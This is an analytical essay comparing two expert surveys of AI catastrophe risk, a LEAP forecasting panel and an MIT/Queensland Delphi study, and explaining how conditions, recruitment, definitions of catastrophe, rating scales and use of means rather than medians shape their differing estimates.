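A conditional forecast reflects not only the stated condition but also whatever else the forecaster infers from it. A person asked to imagine rapid AI progress may also picture companies racing one another and governments not intervening, which could be dangerous at any speed. The panel's figures therefore don't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk by four fifths.

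Suppose companies are equally likely to race recklessly or to take care. The chance of rapid progress is 80% if they race and 20% if they don't. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if they race and 2% if they don't, however fast AI progresses. If progress is rapid, there is an 80% chance that the companies raced, so the risk is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2%, or 8.4%. If progress is slow, the risk is 3.6%. Forecasters would be right to put the risk more than twice as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, even though a law that slowed AI down without making companies more careful would not reduce the risk.

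The bias could also run the other way. A major war might both slow AI progress and lead armies to deploy unreliable AI weapons, which would raise the risk in the slow scenario.

The institute says only that the scenarios help to "partially" identify the added risk from rapid progress, which is fair. Panelists blamed the shorter time to adapt, so at least part of the fivefold difference reflects a belief about cause and effect. A follow-up question could isolate that part by giving a reason for the fast progress, such as an unexpected technical discovery. Karger and colleagues did something similar when they told their Covid forecasters to assume that each policy took effect immediately.

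### Why the figures are lower than in 2022

In the 2022 tournament, AI experts gave a median of 12% for nearly the same outcome by 2100. The last column below uses the example weights from above.

| Catastrophe from AI | AI experts, 2022 | LEAP experts, slow progress | LEAP experts, rapid progress | LEAP experts, example of an overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.35% | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3–0.7% |
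| By 2050 | 5% | 1% | 5% | 1.9–3.9% |
| By 2100 | 12% | 2% | 10% | 3.8–7.8% |

The 10% is the new panel's estimate for rapid progress, while the 12% is the 2022 experts' estimate of the overall risk. An overall risk is a weighted average of the risks in the separate scenarios, so someone who puts it at 12% must give at least one scenario 12% or more, presumably rapid progress. A panel with the 2022 experts' views would therefore probably have given rapid progress more than 12%. This means that asking about each scenario separately can't explain why the new figures are lower, and that it makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

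The later date doesn't explain it in any simple way either. Between 2022 and 2026 AI improved faster than most forecasters had expected, and LEAP's experts came to expect a larger impact from it. With the example weights, their estimate of overall risk by 2030 is similar to the 2022 figure or higher, although only about half as much time remains. Experience may have reassured people about the longer term, as it did for some of the worried participants in the 2023 collaboration.

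Recruitment is a more plausible explanation, since 42% of the tournament's experts had been to an effective altruism meetup. Suppose everyone linked to the movement gives a figure above the group's median. The median then falls at the 86th percentile of everyone else's answers if they make up 42% of the group, but at the 57th if they make up 12%, as in LEAP's weighted first wave. When opinions range from one in a thousand to near certainty, that gap could easily account for the whole difference between the panels. The example is extreme, because some people in the movement give low estimates, and attending a meetup is not the same as having ties to the movement.

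Chance may have contributed too, because only about 30 AI experts answered in 2022. For a random sample of 30, the 95% confidence interval for the median runs from about the 10th-lowest answer to the 21st, which is a wide range when people disagree so much.

### A Delphi study of 24 risks

The survey from MIT and Queensland used the Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described in a 1963 paper. Experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Anonymity makes it harder for senior or forceful people to sway the rest. The repeated rounds let people who misread a definition correct their answers.

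Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 272 experts from 37 countries. Each needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. The team wrote to 826 people from its own database and from participants' nominations of colleagues, and 163 completed the survey. The other 109 seem to have come through a public self-nomination form or professional networks.

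In the first round, in September 2025, experts rated the risks and could explain their ratings. In October they saw charts of everyone's ratings along with the anonymous explanations, and could revise their own ratings. The team repeated the process in November, and 214 people completed all three rounds.

The study divides AI risk into 24 domains, from discrimination to misalignment (AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones). Experts rated only the domains they said they knew, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each domain, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic) according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once for a "business as usual" scenario, in which nobody adds new safety measures for AI, and once for one in which people take practical and cost-effective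 precautions.

| Mean chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 | Business as usual | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 domains had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. Even with precautions, every domain had at least a 5% chance.

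Readers can't add these chances together, because the domains overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. Competition between developers makes other harms more likely rather than being a harm in itself. If 18 domains each had a 10% chance of catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If a single disaster would count in every domain, that chance could be as low as 21.5%, the highest figure for any one domain. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the combined chance, and they warn against inferring a high one.

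### A million deaths or $100 billion

The two studies use the word "catastrophe" for events of very different sizes. One sets the threshold at the deaths of a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people. In the Delphi study, an event reaches the top level of the scale if it causes one million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, a power failure across several countries, the collapse of democracy worldwide or a global loss of privacy.

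MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the web page that presents the study, lists deaths, financial loss and intangible harms as alternatives. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) left out this distinction when it reported a one-in-five chance that AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause "mass harm that could kill millions". An expert could have given dangerous capabilities 20 points while thinking mainly of financial loss.

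The financial threshold is not very high for harm that builds up over five years. Saeri and colleagues first set it at $10 billion, but raised it because some risks already cost more than that every year. In LEAP's Wave 9, the median expert expected Americans to report $25 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031, even with slow AI progress. Filling in the years between gives a total of about $170 billion for 2026 to 2030. AI won't be responsible for all of that, but an expert who blamed it for most of the losses and counted the five-year total could call the harm catastrophic even if nobody died.

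LEAP's forecasts also show how much a lower threshold can raise an estimate. The experts gave a 62% chance that AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that, if it did, this would happen by 2031, which implies about a 15% chance by 2031. In the same survey, they gave 0.08% or 1% for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2030. They therefore judged the smaller event to be between 15 and 190 times as likely. The Delphi study's 21.5% is between 20 and 270 times as high as LEAP's figures for the larger event, so a difference in definition could account for most of the gap between the two studies.

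Counting only deaths leads to a similar conclusion. Even if the Delphi experts really saw a 21.5% chance of a million deaths, they could still agree with LEAP on the chance of 800 million deaths. The two would match if each tenfold increase in the death toll made an event three to seven times less likely, which isn't an extraordinary assumption.

Some disagreement probably remains, because the Delphi experts gave 21.5% for one domain, while LEAP's 15% covers every way AI could do the damage and includes events with as few as 50 deaths. However, LEAP's question doesn't count the loss of privacy or democracy, which some of the Delphi experts may have had in mind.

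The definition also affects Saeri and colleagues' policy conclusion. They say that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, and cite dam safety guidelines. This is convincing if the catastrophe is a million deaths, but less clearly so if it is a financial loss spread over the world economy. The published percentages don't show how much of the 10% is for each.

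### What else could raise or lower the answers

| | LEAP, Wave 9 | Delphi study |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | May–June 2026 | September–November 2025 |
| Cause of the harm | AI as a whole | 24 overlapping domains |
| Condition | Slow or rapid AI progress | No new precautions, or practical ones |
| Form of the answer | A probability | 100 points over five levels |
| Published figure | Median | Mean |
| Reward | Payment, plus prizes for accuracy | No accuracy prize described; many experts became co-authors |
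| Feedback | The panel's results after each survey | Other experts' answers and reasons between rounds |

Reporting a mean instead of a median could make a large difference. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the mean for the general extinction question was about three times the median. The Delphi experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophic harm, so their medians may also be well below their means. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so readers can check this.

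The rating scale may also push the answers up. People who are unsure how to divide 100 points among five options tend to spread them fairly evenly, which psychologists call partition dependence. An even split puts 20 points on catastrophic harm, close to the highest averages in the study. If 40% of the experts in a domain split their points evenly and the rest gave catastrophe 5%, the mean would be 11%, enough to put the domain among the 18. The experts also had to use whole points, so they couldn't enter a probability such as 0.08%, whereas LEAP's panelists could.

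The Delphi study's assumption of business as usual explains less of the difference. LEAP's experts were free to expect new precautions, and their median forecast was a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. But in the Delphi study, the estimated chance for dangerous capabilities fell only from 21.5% to 12% when experts assumed precautions, less than a factor of two.

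Pressure towards consensus, the usual worry about Delphi studies, wouldn't necessarily raise the mean. Suppose five experts say 0%, 0%, 5%, 20% and 75%. Their mean is 20% and their median is 5%. If everyone then moves halfway to the mean, the answers become 10%, 10%, 12.5%, 20% and 47.5%. The mean is still 20%, although the median has more than doubled. The mean would rise only if the experts with low estimates moved up by more in total than those with high estimates moved down. The experts also didn't end up agreeing on priorities. When all of them could choose their three greatest concerns, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was on only 27% of the lists.

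Rewards are also unlikely to explain much of the gap. LEAP's accuracy prizes may encourage more careful answers about 2030, but a prize shared among many questions gives forecasters little reason to think hard about one rare event. LEAP's survey also came at least six months later, after further rapid progress in AI. That should, if anything, have raised its figures, but they were still lower.

Recruitment probably contributed to the difference, but nobody can say how much. The Delphi experts specialise in AI risk, many seem to have volunteered, and each rated the dangers they knew best. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that all of this may have made these experts more worried than others. LEAP's panel includes economists and company staff who don't work on risk. But LEAP's panel also answered a different question on a different scale, so comparing the results can't separate the effect of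 the people from that of the scale or the feedback.

Saeri and colleagues defend their figures by noting that forecasting platforms give figures within an order of magnitude of theirs. By that standard, 21.5% would be consistent with anything from about 2% upwards. A better check would be to give both panels the same questions. The organisers could ask half of LEAP's experts, chosen at random, for the probability that AI kills a million people by 2030, and ask the other half to spread 100 points over levels of harm defined only by number of deaths. Any large difference between the halves would come from the scale. Asking the Delphi experts the same two questions would then show how much the results depend on who answers.
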